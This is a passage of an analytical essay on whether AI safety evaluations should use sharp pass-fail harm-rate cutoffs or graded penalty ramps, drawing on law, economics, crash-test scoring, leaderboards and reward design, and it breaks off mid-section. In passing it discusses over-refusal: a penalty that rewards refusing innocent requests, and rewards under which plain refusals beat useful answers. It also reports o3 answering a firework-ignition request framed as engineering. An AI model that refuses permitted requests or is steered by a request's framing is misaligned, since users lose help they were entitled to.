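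A sharp cutoff prevents bargaining only to the extent that people can measure which side of it a case falls on. Kolber notes that a drug seller who can prove he was 1,005 feet from the school has no reason to accept any extra punishment, and prosecutors who can prove he was at 995 feet have no reason to offer a lighter sentence. But when the facts are in doubt, a defendant with an even chance of acquittal or a mandatory thirty years might settle for fifteen. Safety tests involve a lot of this kind of doubt. B's developer needs to overturn only one label, so the bargaining that the cutoff was meant to prevent returns as a dispute about labels. An organisation that keeps a sharp cutoff for its firmness therefore has to fix the judge model, its instructions and the appeals procedure before the test begins.

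### Does a line change what people accept?

Some defenders of sharp lines say that a legal limit teaches people what is acceptable, as well as sorting cases. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021) tested this in *Law and Norms*, a working paper with about 5,800 participants in Britain and China. They reasoned that without a law, nobody would see a sharp moral difference between selling alcohol to someone aged 17 years and 11 months and selling it to someone a month or two older. If people's judgements change abruptly at exactly 18, they argued, the law must be responsible.

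In the main experiment, 1,248 British participants read short stories about people on either side of five legal limits. The character in each story knew the limit and could check which side of it they were on. Each participant saw only one version of a story, so nobody could compare the legal version with the illegal one, and ten unrelated stories disguised the purpose. Participants rated the behaviour on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate). Most could win £30 by correctly predicting the most common rating, which gave them a reason to report what they thought society believes rather than only their own opinion.

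| Behaviour | Legal limit | Drop in average rating across the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sex with a younger person | Age 16 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Selling alcohol to a young person | Age 18 | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Bringing undeclared cash into the country | €10,000 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Driving after drinking | 0.08% blood alcohol | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Driving on a motorway | 70 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

The ranges cover the participant groups and ways of asking. For age and cash, changes of the same size that didn't cross the limit made hardly any difference. The effect was weaker for the two driving laws, and among students the estimated jump at the speed limit was not statistically significant.

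The researchers then tested whether any salient number would produce a jump in ratings. They told another 1,554 people about limits with no legal force, such as 75 mph, proposed in a petition, or 0.075% blood alcohol, favoured by a panel of scientists. In seven of ten tests, these invented limits produced no significant jump. In two others, the jump was much smaller than at the real limit, and in one of those, ratings improved above 75 mph instead of worsening. Only the scientists' blood-alcohol limit had as large an effect as the legal one, and only with one of the two methods of asking.

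Lane and colleagues explain the results by what lawbreaking reveals about a person. Someone who risks a fine and a criminal record for a slightly larger gain probably cares less about others than someone who stops at the limit. This inference is weaker if people cross the line by accident or if the police can't measure accurately whether they crossed it, and participants who believed either of these about a law did tend to show smaller jumps. The final version of the study, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, added the United States and brought the total to 7,000 participants. Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, again found that laws shift norms, this time with about 4,000 people. This doesn't show that laws always do so equally, and Leibovitch and Teichman (2025), in *Normative Ambiguity, Social Norms, and the Expressive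 Power of Law*, criticise earlier studies for asking only whether the effect exists and neglecting the conditions that make it larger or smaller.

These findings give only modest support to safety cutoffs. A company's internal limit resembles the petition more than the law, since nobody gets a criminal record for missing it. A standard tied to registration, such as China's GB/T 45654-2025, has a better chance of shaping what developers regard as acceptable. But developers don't choose a harm rate the way a shopkeeper chooses to sell someone alcohol. They can exceed the cutoff through bad luck or a strict judge, which makes exceeding it more like speeding than selling alcohol. The participants also rated individuals, not companies, and the experiments measured opinions about behaviour rather than behaviour itself.

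Even where the effect carries over, it has drawbacks. If a cutoff leads people to think that 2.1% is disgraceful and 1.9% is fine, it adds to the stigma Eisenberg describes and misleads the public about the difference between A and B.

### A fixed limit or a charge

Economists have a more exact way to decide when a fixed limit is worth having, developed for problems such as pollution, where a regulator can either cap a factory's emissions or charge for each tonne. In a safety rule, the cutoff corresponds to the cap, and the charge corresponds to an exchange rate that lowers a model's score for each percentage point of harm.

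Weitzman showed that a regulator who knows everything can use either a cap or a charge, because for any cap there is normally a charge that leads to the same emissions. The choice matters when the regulator doesn't know how much it costs to cut emissions. A cap then leaves the marginal cost uncertain, while a charge leaves the quantity of emissions uncertain (Baldursson 2004), so the regulator has to decide which uncertainty would do more harm. Weitzman's extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Too few planes would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless, so it is better to order the right number than to offer a price and see how many turn up.

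The same reasoning works for language models. Suppose an evaluator doesn't know whether a developer will find it easy or hard to reduce harm. At a harm rate of 2%, an "easy" developer gives up helpfulness at a rate of 5 points per percentage point of harm removed, and a "hard" one at a rate of 15. For both, that rate rises by 5 with each percentage point removed. Under a 2% cap, both developers stop at 2%. If the evaluator instead deducts 10 points per percentage point of harm, each developer keeps reducing harm until further reductions would lose more points in helpfulness than they save in deductions. The easy developer stops at 1% and the hard one at 3%.

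Whether that is an improvement depends on the damage done by additional harm, measured here in the same points:

| Damage from each additional percentage point of harm | Easy developer: charge compared with cap | Hard developer: charge compared with cap |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | Prevents 10 points of damage, costs 7.5 of helpfulness: better by 2.5 | Adds 10 points of damage, saves 12.5 of helpfulness: better by 2.5 |
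| Rises from 0 at 1% to 10 at 2% and 20 at 3% | Prevents 5 points of damage, costs 7.5 of helpfulness: worse by 2.5 | Adds 15 points of damage, saves 12.5 of helpfulness: worse by 2.5 |

With flat damage the charge wins, because the easy developer does more of the work and the hard one does less. With steeply rising damage the cap wins, because it stops the hard developer from drifting into the range where harm is most destructive. Weitzman's general result, rewritten for harm, is

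advantage of the charge = s² × (c − d) / (2c²)

where s² is the variance of the developer's unknown costs, c is how fast the cost of further reductions rises, and d is how fast the damage from additional harm rises. Here s² is 25 and c is 5. With d at 0 the charge is better by 2.5, and with d at 10 it is worse by 2.5. The cap wins whenever d is greater than c. The regulator's uncertainty about the damage itself doesn't appear in the formula, as Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, points out, though this relies on Weitzman's assumption that surprises about damage and surprises about cost are unrelated.

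Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, reply that the cap does better only because Weitzman limited the regulator to a single fixed price. The charge can instead rise with the damage. In the second row of the table, an evaluator could charge nothing for additional harm at 1%, a rate of 10 at 2% and a rate of 20 at 3%. The easy developer would then stop at about 1.7% and the hard one at about 2.3%, both about 0.8 points better than under the cap. Kaplow and Shavell add that a regulator who is unsure of the damage can charge for the expected damage and still do better than with a cap.

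Weitzman considered a full schedule of prices, and even a two-tier price, but set them aside, arguing that complicated instructions have their own drawbacks. That is a weak objection to a scoring formula, which a spreadsheet can apply to any number of models. A better objection is that the evaluator can't base a penalty on the damage itself. Kang (2024), in *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, studies regulators who have to tax a product because they can't tax the harm it causes, and finds that bans and other quantity controls can then be the best policy. A harm rate is also only a proxy for damage, because it leaves out severity and how often users make each kind of request, so even a penalty that tracks the harm rate exactly may track the damage poorly.

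### Rude jokes and weapons instructions

For frequent, mild offence, the economic test favours a deduction over a cap. The thousandth crude joke probably annoys its reader about as much as the first, so total harm rises roughly in proportion to the number of jokes. Supporters of carbon taxes often argue similarly that each extra tonne of emissions does roughly the same damage, according to Pizer's *Climate Change Catastrophes*, which then examines how the possibility of catastrophe affects that argument. A cap on crude jokes would exclude some very helpful models to prevent harm that a modest deduction already accounts for. The exception is harm that accumulates on one person, such as a stream of abusive messages to the same teenager.

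The severity of a catastrophe isn't enough to show that a model's rare help with one calls for a cap. Suppose each answer to a would-be poisoner carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of a disaster. Twenty answers then carry almost exactly twenty times the chance that one does. The expected damage is huge, but it rises in proportion to the number of answers, so on this test the right response is a huge penalty for each answer.

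A cap makes sense if the damage curve bends sharply. This could happen because dangerous answers combine, as when one supplies a recipe and another explains how to avoid detection. It could also happen because the first complete recipe does nearly all the damage, since people can copy it without limit. In that second case, a charge that followed the curve would be enormous for the first leak and close to nothing for the rest, so Kaplow and Shavell's schedule would jump sharply at the same point as a cap of zero.

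It also matters whether anyone can correct a mistake. One of Kaplow and Shavell's answers to Weitzman is that the state can adjust a charge after learning that it doesn't match the damage. Complaints will show a developer that the deduction for crude jokes is too small, but the developer might not learn that the deduction for helping to cause a pandemic is too small until a pandemic has started.

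A single 2.0% cutoff on a mixed set of prompts therefore suits neither kind of harm. It can exclude a model for 21 crude jokes and admit one that gave 20 sets of weapons instructions. Evaluators who want to cap catastrophic help need a separate test with a much lower cutoff, and it will be hard to verify that a model meets it. A model that gives no harmful responses to 1,000 independently drawn prompts might still have a true rate of up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

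### Small steps add up

Someone who finds both sides persuasive may want a rule that lets a large enough gain in helpfulness outweigh any trivial difference in harm, but lets no gain outweigh a large difference. They will also want the ranking to be transitive, so that if Q beats P and R beats Q, then R beats P. If helpfulness has no upper limit, no rule can meet all three requirements.

The proof starts with a model whose harm rate is 1.0%. An increase of 0.1 percentage points is trivial, so some gain in helpfulness must be enough to outweigh it. A second model with a harm rate of 1.1% could therefore be helpful enough to beat the first. By the same reasoning, a third model at 1.2% could beat the second. After 50 such steps the harm rate is 6.0%, and since the ranking is transitive, the last model beats the first. This contradicts the rule, under which no gain in helpfulness can outweigh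 a difference as large as five percentage points. Smaller steps or a larger forbidden difference lead to the same contradiction after more steps.

The argument works only if there is always enough additional helpfulness for the next step, which may not be true on a scale from 0 to 100. If each step needs one extra point, 50 steps need 50 points, and the chain fits between scores of 40 and 90. If each step needs three, 50 steps need 150 points, and the chain runs out after 33. An exchange rate of 30 points of helpfulness per percentage point of harm therefore meets all three requirements, provided that "large" means more than about 3.3 percentage points. B still beats A, because its extra 0.2 percentage points of harm subtract only 6 points from its lead of 22. D's harm rate is 5.6 percentage points above C's, which would take 168 points of helpfulness to offset. This protection depends entirely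 on scores stopping at 100. If the evaluators later add harder tasks and let scores go higher, a sufficiently capable model can offset any harm rate.

The gate avoids the contradiction by giving up the requirement about trivial differences. Its ranking is transitive, and no amount of helpfulness can make up for a harm rate above the cutoff, but it ranks B below A. On an open-ended scale, anyone who wants an absolute limit has to accept a result like this somewhere. A penalty that grows without bound as the harm rate nears the limit makes the approach gradual, but helpfulness still can't offset the final step over the limit. This is a good reason to have a sharp cutoff, but it doesn't help in deciding where to put it.

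Law has similar trouble with cases that involve several criteria. Katz and Sandroni argue that intermediate cases of this kind are inherently difficult to rank, so they expect courts to keep making either-or decisions. The *Introduction* to a 2021 issue of *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* on legal discontinuity summarises their argument.

A tempting compromise is to ignore harm differences that are too small to measure reliably. Suppose a buyer treats two models as equally safe if their harm rates differ by less than 0.5 percentage points, and then picks the more helpful one. If the difference is larger, the buyer picks the safer one. Now consider three more invented models:

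| Model | Harm rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0% | 60 |
| Y | 1.4% | 70 |
| Z | 1.8% | 80 |

Y beats X, because their harm rates are only 0.4 points apart and Y is more helpful. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z, because their harm rates are 0.8 points apart and X is safer. Whichever model the buyer chooses, one of the others beats it.

The order of the comparisons decides the winner. If the buyer compares X with Y first and then compares the winner with Z, Z wins. Starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with X and Z leads to Y. An employee who prepares the shortlist could pick the model without breaking any rule.

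The same flaw can let a product get steadily worse. If a developer checks only that each new version is less than 0.5 points more harmful than the last, the harm rate can rise from 1.0% to 5.0% in ten releases without a failed check. The release check in *Governance-as-Code* would have this problem if a provider updated the pass rate claimed in its documentation after every release. With a claimed pass rate of 97% and a tolerated drop of two points, the provider could release a version at 95%, then 93%, then 91%. The next could fall no lower than the outside floor of 90%.

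## Replacing the cutoff with a gradual penalty

A penalty ramp lowers a model's score gradually as its harm rate rises across a set range. The evaluator ranks models by a single score that combines helpfulness and harm. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022), a paper on leaderboards for search systems, describes the same choice between a cutoff and a combined score, with speed in place of safety. An organiser can set a limit on delay and rank the eligible systems by accuracy, or can weight accuracy, delay and cost into one number. According to the paper, the single number is the most flexible option and the only one that ranks every system.

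### Building a ramp

The evaluator has to decide where the penalty starts and ends, what shape it has in between, and whether it multiplies the helpfulness score or subtracts from it.

Suppose a buyer doesn't mind harm rates up to 1%, would never use a model at 3% or above, and draws a straight line between the two. If u is the helpfulness score and h is the harm rate in percent, the final score is u × m, where

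m = 1 if h is 1 or less
m = (3 − h) / 2 if h is between 1 and 3
m = 0 if h is 3 or more

Crash testers score cars in a similar way. Global NCAP's *Assessment Protocol Adult Occupant Protection* (2025) gives each part of a test dummy's body up to four points. If the dummy's chest is compressed by 22 mm or less, the car gets all four. At 32 mm it gets two, and at 42 mm it gets none. Some of these limits correspond to estimated injury risks, such as a 5% risk of serious injury at 22 mm. To set equally well-grounded limits, an evaluator of language models would need to know how much damage each harm rate does, and the rate alone gives little information about that.

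Here are the four invented models under this ramp and three alternatives:

| Model | Harm rate | Helpfulness score | Ramp from 1% to 3% | Ramp from 2% to 4% | Logistic curve centred on 2% | 10 points off per percentage point above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9% | 62 | 34.1 | 62 | 34.1 | 62 |
| B | 2.1% | 84 | 37.8 | 79.8 | 37.8 | 83 |
| C | 0.4% | 70 | 70 | 70 | 67.3 | 70 |
| D | 6.0% | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 50 |

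B beats A under all four rules, so two extra harmful responses no longer outweigh a 22-point lead in helpfulness. But C comes first under the first ramp and B under the second, so the winner now depends on where the ramp is placed. If the buyer keeps the ramp two points wide and moves it upwards, B overtakes C when the start passes about 1.77%. At that point both models have a final score of 70, so a buyer who places the ramp slightly too high or too low loses very little, whereas a small mistake in placing the gate's cutoff could lose the buyer 14 points of helpfulness.

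The logistic curve is a smooth S-shape with no corners:

m = 1 / (1 + e^(s × (h − c)))

Here c is the harm rate at which a model keeps half its score, and s sets the steepness. With c at 2 and s at 2, the curve is as steep in the middle as the first ramp, and A and B get the same scores as they do under that ramp, to one decimal place. The results differ at the ends, where C loses 2.7 points despite its very low harm rate, and D keeps a trace of its score because the curve never reaches zero.

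An exponential curve falls fastest at the start and never reaches zero. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) uses one as a second score for how well models extract instructions about altitudes, headings and runways. The score is e^(−3m), where m is the weighted share of details the model missed. If the weights add up to 1, a model that misses everything still gets about 5% of the maximum score. In a safety test, this curve suits someone who thinks the first few harmful responses matter most.

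The subtractive penalty in the last column is

final score = u − k × max(0, h − 2)

where k is the number of points deducted for each percentage point of harm above 2%. The "max" keeps the penalty at zero for models below 2%. B is only 0.1 percentage points over, so it falls below C only if k exceeds 140, and below A only if k exceeds 220. D is 4 points over and falls below both of them once k exceeds 7. Any k between 7 and 140 therefore gives the order B, C, A, D, and two people who disagree enormously about k can still agree on which model to buy.

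*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar formula to train systems that choose actions, such as medical treatments. It defines utility as the outcome minus a "risk-aversion factor" times the harm rate. Its penalty applies to any harm rate above zero, whereas the formula above penalizes only harm rates above 2%.

### The exchange rate inside the formula

With the subtractive form, the exchange rate is simply k. With a multiplier, it takes a little calculus to find. On the ramp from 1% to 3%, the final score is u × (3 − h) / 2. A small increase in harm, dh, lowers the score by (u / 2) × dh. A small increase in helpfulness, du, raises it by ((3 − h) / 2) × du. The two cancel out when

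du / dh = u / (3 − h)

For B this is 84 / 0.9, or about 93 points of helpfulness per percentage point of harm. Few buyers who choose a ramp from 1% to 3% will realise they have agreed to this rate. The rate also rises as harm approaches 3%. If B gave one more harmful response, it would need 10.5 more points of helpfulness to keep its score, and for a model as helpful as B with a harm rate of 2.9%, the rate would be 840. Because of this rise, a ramp that reaches zero avoids the chain of small trades that can otherwise make any amount of harm acceptable.

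The rate also depends on helpfulness. At a given harm rate, a multiplier reduces every helpfulness score by the same percentage, so a more helpful model loses more points. A model with B's harm rate but a helpfulness score of only 20 therefore faces a rate of 22. This might be sensible if a more capable model's harmful answers do more damage, but the evaluator should choose it deliberately.

The United Nations Development Programme ran into this problem with its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 it switched from the arithmetic mean of the three components to their geometric mean, which multiplies them together, because it didn't want the index to treat them as perfect substitutes. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that under the new formula, the extra income per person needed to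 make up for losing a year of life expectancy was $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The formula made a year of life worth over 17,000 times more in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher.

In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) reports that Francisco Rodriguez, a defender of the index, called it "incorrect" even to calculate these trade-offs. Ravallion found this puzzling, because Rodriguez also criticised the old index for assuming constant trade-offs. The formula for any combined score sets an exchange rate between its components, whether or not the designer worked it out.

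Sensible exchange rates don't guarantee a sensible ranking. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* examined Ravallion's alternative to the Human Development Index and found that its trade-offs were more sensible than the index's but its rankings were less sensible. An evaluator should therefore calculate the exchange rates at several points on the ramp and also check the resulting ranking of some models that people already know well.

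An organiser can also estimate exchange rates from the candidates themselves. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy* recommends a method of this kind, Dynascores, for search leaderboards. It divides each measurement by an average rate of substitution between that measurement and accuracy, then applies weights that the organiser chooses. The average comes from the systems on the leaderboard, so a new entrant can change it, and the trade-offs it reflects may be very different from those a buyer should accept.

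### Narrow ramps and noisy tests

A ramp turns random variation in the harm rate into random variation in the final score. The standard error of B's harm rate, or the typical chance error in a 1,000-prompt test, is about 0.45 percentage points. On a ramp two points wide, B loses 42 points for each percentage point of harm, so one standard error moves its score by about 19 points. Narrower ramps make this worse:

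| Ramp | Change in B's score from one harmful response | Change from one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 4% | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| 1% to 3% | 4.2 | 19 |
| 1.5% to 2.5% | 8.4 | Up to 38 |
| 1.9% to 2.1% | Up to 42 | Up to 84 |

With a ramp from 2.0% to 2.1%, a model with 20 harmful responses keeps its whole score and one with 21 gets zero, just as with the original gate. A steep logistic curve has nearly the same effect. If s is 20 instead of 2, A scores 54.6 and B scores 10.0.

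A narrow ramp centred on an existing cutoff can still leave a model's score sensitive to a single response. Global NCAP uses such a ramp to penalise movement of the steering column in a crash. The penalty starts at 90% of a recommended limit and reaches a full point at 110%. The equivalent for a 2.0% cutoff would be a ramp from 1.8% to 2.2%, on which a single harmful response would change B's score by 21 points. A wider ramp reduces this sensitivity, and so does a larger test, but larger tests are expensive. Even on a ramp from 1% to 3%, the evaluator would need about 14,500 prompts to get the standard error of B's score down to 5 points.

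Chance can also change the winner. Under the gate, B would come first in 47% of new tests. On the ramp from 2% to 4%, B stays ahead of C with up to 23 harmful responses, which would happen in 72% of new tests. On the ramp from 1% to 3%, it would need 13 or fewer, which would happen in only 4%. When the final scores are close, a single response can still change the winner. On the ramp from 2% to 4%, B scores 71.4 with 23 harmful responses and 67.2 with 24, while C scores 70.

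### Libra-Leaderboard, a ranking without a gate

*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by a combination of safety and capability, without excluding any model. Its first release covered 26 models, all now old, and used 57 datasets to measure safety. Some of those datasets test for over-refusal, so a model that refuses everything does not get a perfect safety score.

If x is the safety score and y the capability score, both from 0 to 1, the overall score is

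1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

On a graph of safety against capability, this metric measures how close a model is to the corner where both are perfect. Li and colleagues compared it with a simple average and the root mean square, √((x² + y²) / 2). They rejected both alternatives because, under either, a large improvement in one score can make up for neglect of the other.

Models A to D show what difference this makes, with helpfulness standing in for capability. The harm rates first have to become safety scores, and the obvious conversion fails. If safety is 1 minus the harm rate, all four models score between 0.94 and 0.996, differences in safety hardly count, and the formula ranks the models in order of helpfulness with D first. Suppose instead that safety falls from 1 at a harm rate of 0% to 0 at 10%:

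| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Root mean square | Distance-to-optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.700 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.813 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.786 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.650 | 0.696 | 0.570 |

C ranks above B on the average and the root mean square, but B ranks above C on Libra's formula because B's two scores are closer together. The formula equals 1 − √((1 − a)² + g²), where a is the average of the two scores and g is half the gap between them. For a given average, a wider gap always lowers the result.

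In MBZUAI's *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025), Haonan Li said that the overall score "penalizes discrepancies between capability and safety scores". This is true only when comparing models with the same average score. If C's safety score rose from 0.96 to 1, the gap between its two scores would widen, but its overall score would rise from 0.786 to 0.788. A developer therefore never loses points by making a model safer if its capability stays the same.

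The exchange rate, in points of helpfulness per point of safety, is (1 − x) / (1 − y), so it also changes from model to model. With the conversion used here, it takes about 1.3 points of helpfulness to offset one more percentage point of harm for C, about 13 for B and about 60 for D. The formula therefore penalises small amounts of harm lightly and further harm more heavily, and nobody has to choose where the penalty starts or ends. But it never excludes a model. One with perfect capability and a safety score of zero would still get 0.29, the same as a model that scored 0.29 on both.

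Averaging safety tests into one score can also hide a poor result on one of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest average, 0.90, even though it scored only 0.25 on a test of whether attackers could extract its hidden instructions.

The harmonic mean, which for two scores x and y is 2xy / (x + y), also penalizes unbalanced models. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses it because an ordinary average lets a high value mask a low one. B again narrowly beats C, 0.814 to 0.810, but with this formula a model that scores zero on either measure gets zero overall.

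### Adding an absolute ceiling

A buyer who likes gradual penalties may still want a harm rate above which no model is acceptable. The ramp from 1% to 3% already sets that limit at 3%, where every model's score reaches zero, so formally excluding models above 3% creates no new jump in score.

The jump returns if a model's score is still above zero at the ceiling. If the buyer uses the ramp from 2% to 4% but excludes every model above 3%, a model as helpful as B would score 42 at exactly 3%, and one more harmful response would exclude it. With the subtractive penalty and k at 10, the same model would score 74 at 3%, ahead of C, and one more harmful response would again exclude it. To avoid this, the buyer would have to raise k to 100, so that the penalty at 3% reduces even a perfect helpfulness score to zero. B itself would still score 74 and come first.

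Adding a hard limit to a gradual penalty can bring back a sharp cutoff, even if the penalized score reaches zero at that limit. Under Global NCAP's crash-test protocol, for example, the chest score falls smoothly to zero at 42 mm of chest compression, which is also a "capping limit". A car with a reading of 41 mm gets 0.2 points for the chest and keeps its points for the head and legs, but a car with a reading over 42 mm loses all its points for the test.

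Global NCAP uses capping limits only for critical parts of the body, which in the frontal test are the head, neck and chest. Damage to the knees or feet only lowers the score. A safety test for language models could similarly apply a capping limit to help with weapons and a gradual penalty to rude jokes. A model that exceeded the weapons limit could then lose its whole score, even if it did well on everything else.

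The hard limit can also be set above the point where the gradual penalty reaches its maximum. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) gives no points for one kind of neck force on a small driver dummy from 2.0 kilonewtons upwards, but sets the hard limit, which it calls the capping value, at 2.7 kilonewtons. A small measurement error around 2.0 therefore can't make the car lose all its points. A similar gap would help in a language-model test, where a few disputed labels can easily push a model over a cutoff.

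### What developers gain by reducing harm

Unlike a gate, a ramp keeps rewarding reductions in harm until the penalty reaches zero. This is what each developer would gain by eliminating a single harmful response:

| Model | Harmful responses out of 1,000 | Gate at 2% | Ramp from 1% to 3% | 10 points off per percentage point above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | Nothing | 3.1 points | Nothing |
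| B | 21 | Moves from excluded to first place | 4.2 points | 1 point |
| C | 4 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| D | 60 | Nothing | Nothing | 1 point |

At first, the ramp from 1% to 3% gives D's developer no more incentive than the gate does, because the model scores zero until it gives fewer than 30 harmful responses. The subtractive penalty rewards D's first improvement as much as its twentieth. To give C's developer a reason to improve, the penalty would have to start at or near 0%.

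Car manufacturers respond strongly to sharp cutoffs. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) studied the American Gas Guzzler Tax, under which a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon owed $4,500 and one rated at 14.4 owed $5,400. They found significantly more cars just on the lower-tax side of a cutoff than chance would explain, and cars that sold well were especially likely to be there. They concluded that these small adjustments to fuel economy did more harm than good.

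American fuel-economy labels had a similar effect even without a tax. They show whole numbers, so a car that gets 29.49 miles per gallon is labelled 29 and one that gets 29.50 is labelled 30. Sallee and Slemrod found that manufacturers adjusted cars to get the higher number. An evaluator who designs a gradual penalty but publishes rounded scores would create small cutoffs wherever the score rounds up.

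Some evidence favors a sharp cutoff. Sallee and Slemrod note that people often respond less than theory predicts to "kinks", points where a tax rate changes but the tax bill doesn't jump. A gradual penalty has kinks where it starts and ends, so developers may give it less attention than a line that decides whether they can sell their model. Sallee and Slemrod also cite simulations by the economists Blinder and Rosen, which found that a subsidy with one sharp threshold can outperform a steady one because less of the money goes to people who would have bought the product anyway. This argument has little relevance to safety scores, since evaluators don't spend money when they award points.

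A ramp can also reward a change that users won't like. On the ramp from 1% to 3%, B's developer gains by removing one harmful response as long as helpfulness falls by less than 8.4 points. The easiest way to do that may be to make B refuse more borderline requests. The helpfulness test has to include innocent requests that sound dangerous, or B can refuse them without losing any points.

### More numbers to defend

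A linear penalty needs at least two numbers, where a pass-fail cutoff needs only one. The evaluator also has to defend the penalty's shape and how much it lets better performance offset worse safety. Developers can calculate which values would help them, so the evaluator should set the formula before anyone sees the results.

The maximum penalty for a failure can change how systems rank. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark with 498 tasks, measures how much coding agents can speed up software. Its scoring formula limits the penalty for a failed task, but the limit is so high that one failure can count about as much as 1,000 ordinary results. When *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) applied a much lower limit, six of the eight submissions changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs swapped order.

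Other rankings hold up better when the penalty changes. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) scores how well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, and subtracts gradually increasing penalties from the scores of models whose confidence hardly varies. It tested nine combinations of starting points for two penalties. Flash scored anywhere from 32 to 58, while Sonnet stayed between 84 and 88. Sonnet was ahead every time, and would also have led by 88 to 60 with no penalties. Someone choosing between the two models therefore doesn't need to settle where the penalties should start, but someone who requires Flash to score at least 50 does.

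An evaluator can publish this kind of check along with the scores. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) ranks models by how much they change their register in response to prompts. It states that four constants in its formula were set by judgement, and it also recalculates the ranking with other combined formulas, including one with equal weights. The same four models came top and the same two came bottom each time, so readers know which places depend on the constants.

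Recalculation can't settle whether helpfulness should make up for harm. Under the subtractive penalty with k at 10, a developer whose model is above 2% can offset an extra percentage point of harm with 10 points of helpfulness. The people who benefit from better answers may not be the people hurt by harmful ones. A buyer who objects to that trade on principle will object at any value of k, and would have to limit the trade with a ceiling or go back to a gate.

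Someone also has to decide whether a model's final score is high enough to release or buy it. If a buyer uses the ramp from 2% to 4% and requires a score of at least 60, the rule again has a sharp cutoff, which now depends on helpfulness. The limit is 20 harmful responses out of 1,000 for a model as helpful as A, 22 for one as helpful as C, 25 for one as helpful as B, and 26 for one as helpful as D. A company might accept this, but a regulator would have to explain to the public why more helpful models may do more harm.

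## What experiments show about hard and graded safety rules

A fair experiment on rules for accepting whole models would be slow and expensive. Developers would have to build models under a gate and again under a penalty ramp, with everything else held constant, and each finished model would give only one result. Rules for single responses are much easier to study, because researchers can keep the same prompts, answers and safety scores, change only the rule, and repeat the comparison thousands of times.

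Developers apply hard and graded safety rules to single responses in two places. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, an automatic grader gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In selection, a trained model writes several answers to one prompt and a program picks the one the user sees. In both, the designer has to decide whether to reject an unsafe answer or only lower its score.

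The results don't transfer directly to verdicts on whole models. A safety score for one answer measures how bad the answer is, or how confident a classifier is that it is bad, whereas a harm rate is the share of bad answers over a whole test. A program that rejects every answer can send a refusal instead, but a buyer who rejects every model has nothing to use. Training also adjusts a model to its reward over hundreds of small steps, which can expose weaknesses in a rule that a developer who gets one verdict a year might never notice.

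### Llama 2's switch

Meta built a cutoff into the training of Llama 2, a chat model from 2023. It trained two reward models, which are programs that score answers. One scored helpfulness and the other safety, because Meta expected a single program to struggle with both. The combined reward was

reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15
reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

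The cutoff therefore matters only for prompts that Meta had not tagged. For those prompts, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. An unhelpful answer can get a higher reward by being less safe. With a helpfulness score of 0.05, its reward is 0.05 at a safety score of 0.16 and 0.14 at a safety score of 0.14. Meta rescaled the rewards before training, which changes these numbers but not their order.

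On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. If it missed an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt, the reward depended only on the answer's helpfulness. On tagged prompts, helpfulness did not count, so a plain refusal could earn a higher reward than a careful and useful answer. In both cases, the rule could not weigh a little harm against a lot of help.

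### From refusing to partly answering

OpenAI later tried a graded reward, a method it used for GPT-5 and described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Its older model o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. It gave full details of a circuit for igniting a firework material when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

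Safe-completions training grades the answer instead of the user's apparent intention. A helpfulness score and a safety score each run from 0 to 1, and

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer that follows the content policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a borderline answer gets something in between. This score is multiplied by the helpfulness score, like the multiplier in a penalty ramp. Suppose a full answer to a borderline question gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while a general answer without the dangerous details gets 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The full answer then scores 0.45 overall and the general one scores 0.6. Under a pass-fail gate that let both through, the full answer would score higher.

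The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. A bare apology scores very low, even though it is safe.

To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one with safe-completions. A model graded their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completions model was safer on "dual-use" prompts, where the user's intention is unclear, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts from the same pool, all on illicit behaviour. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking:

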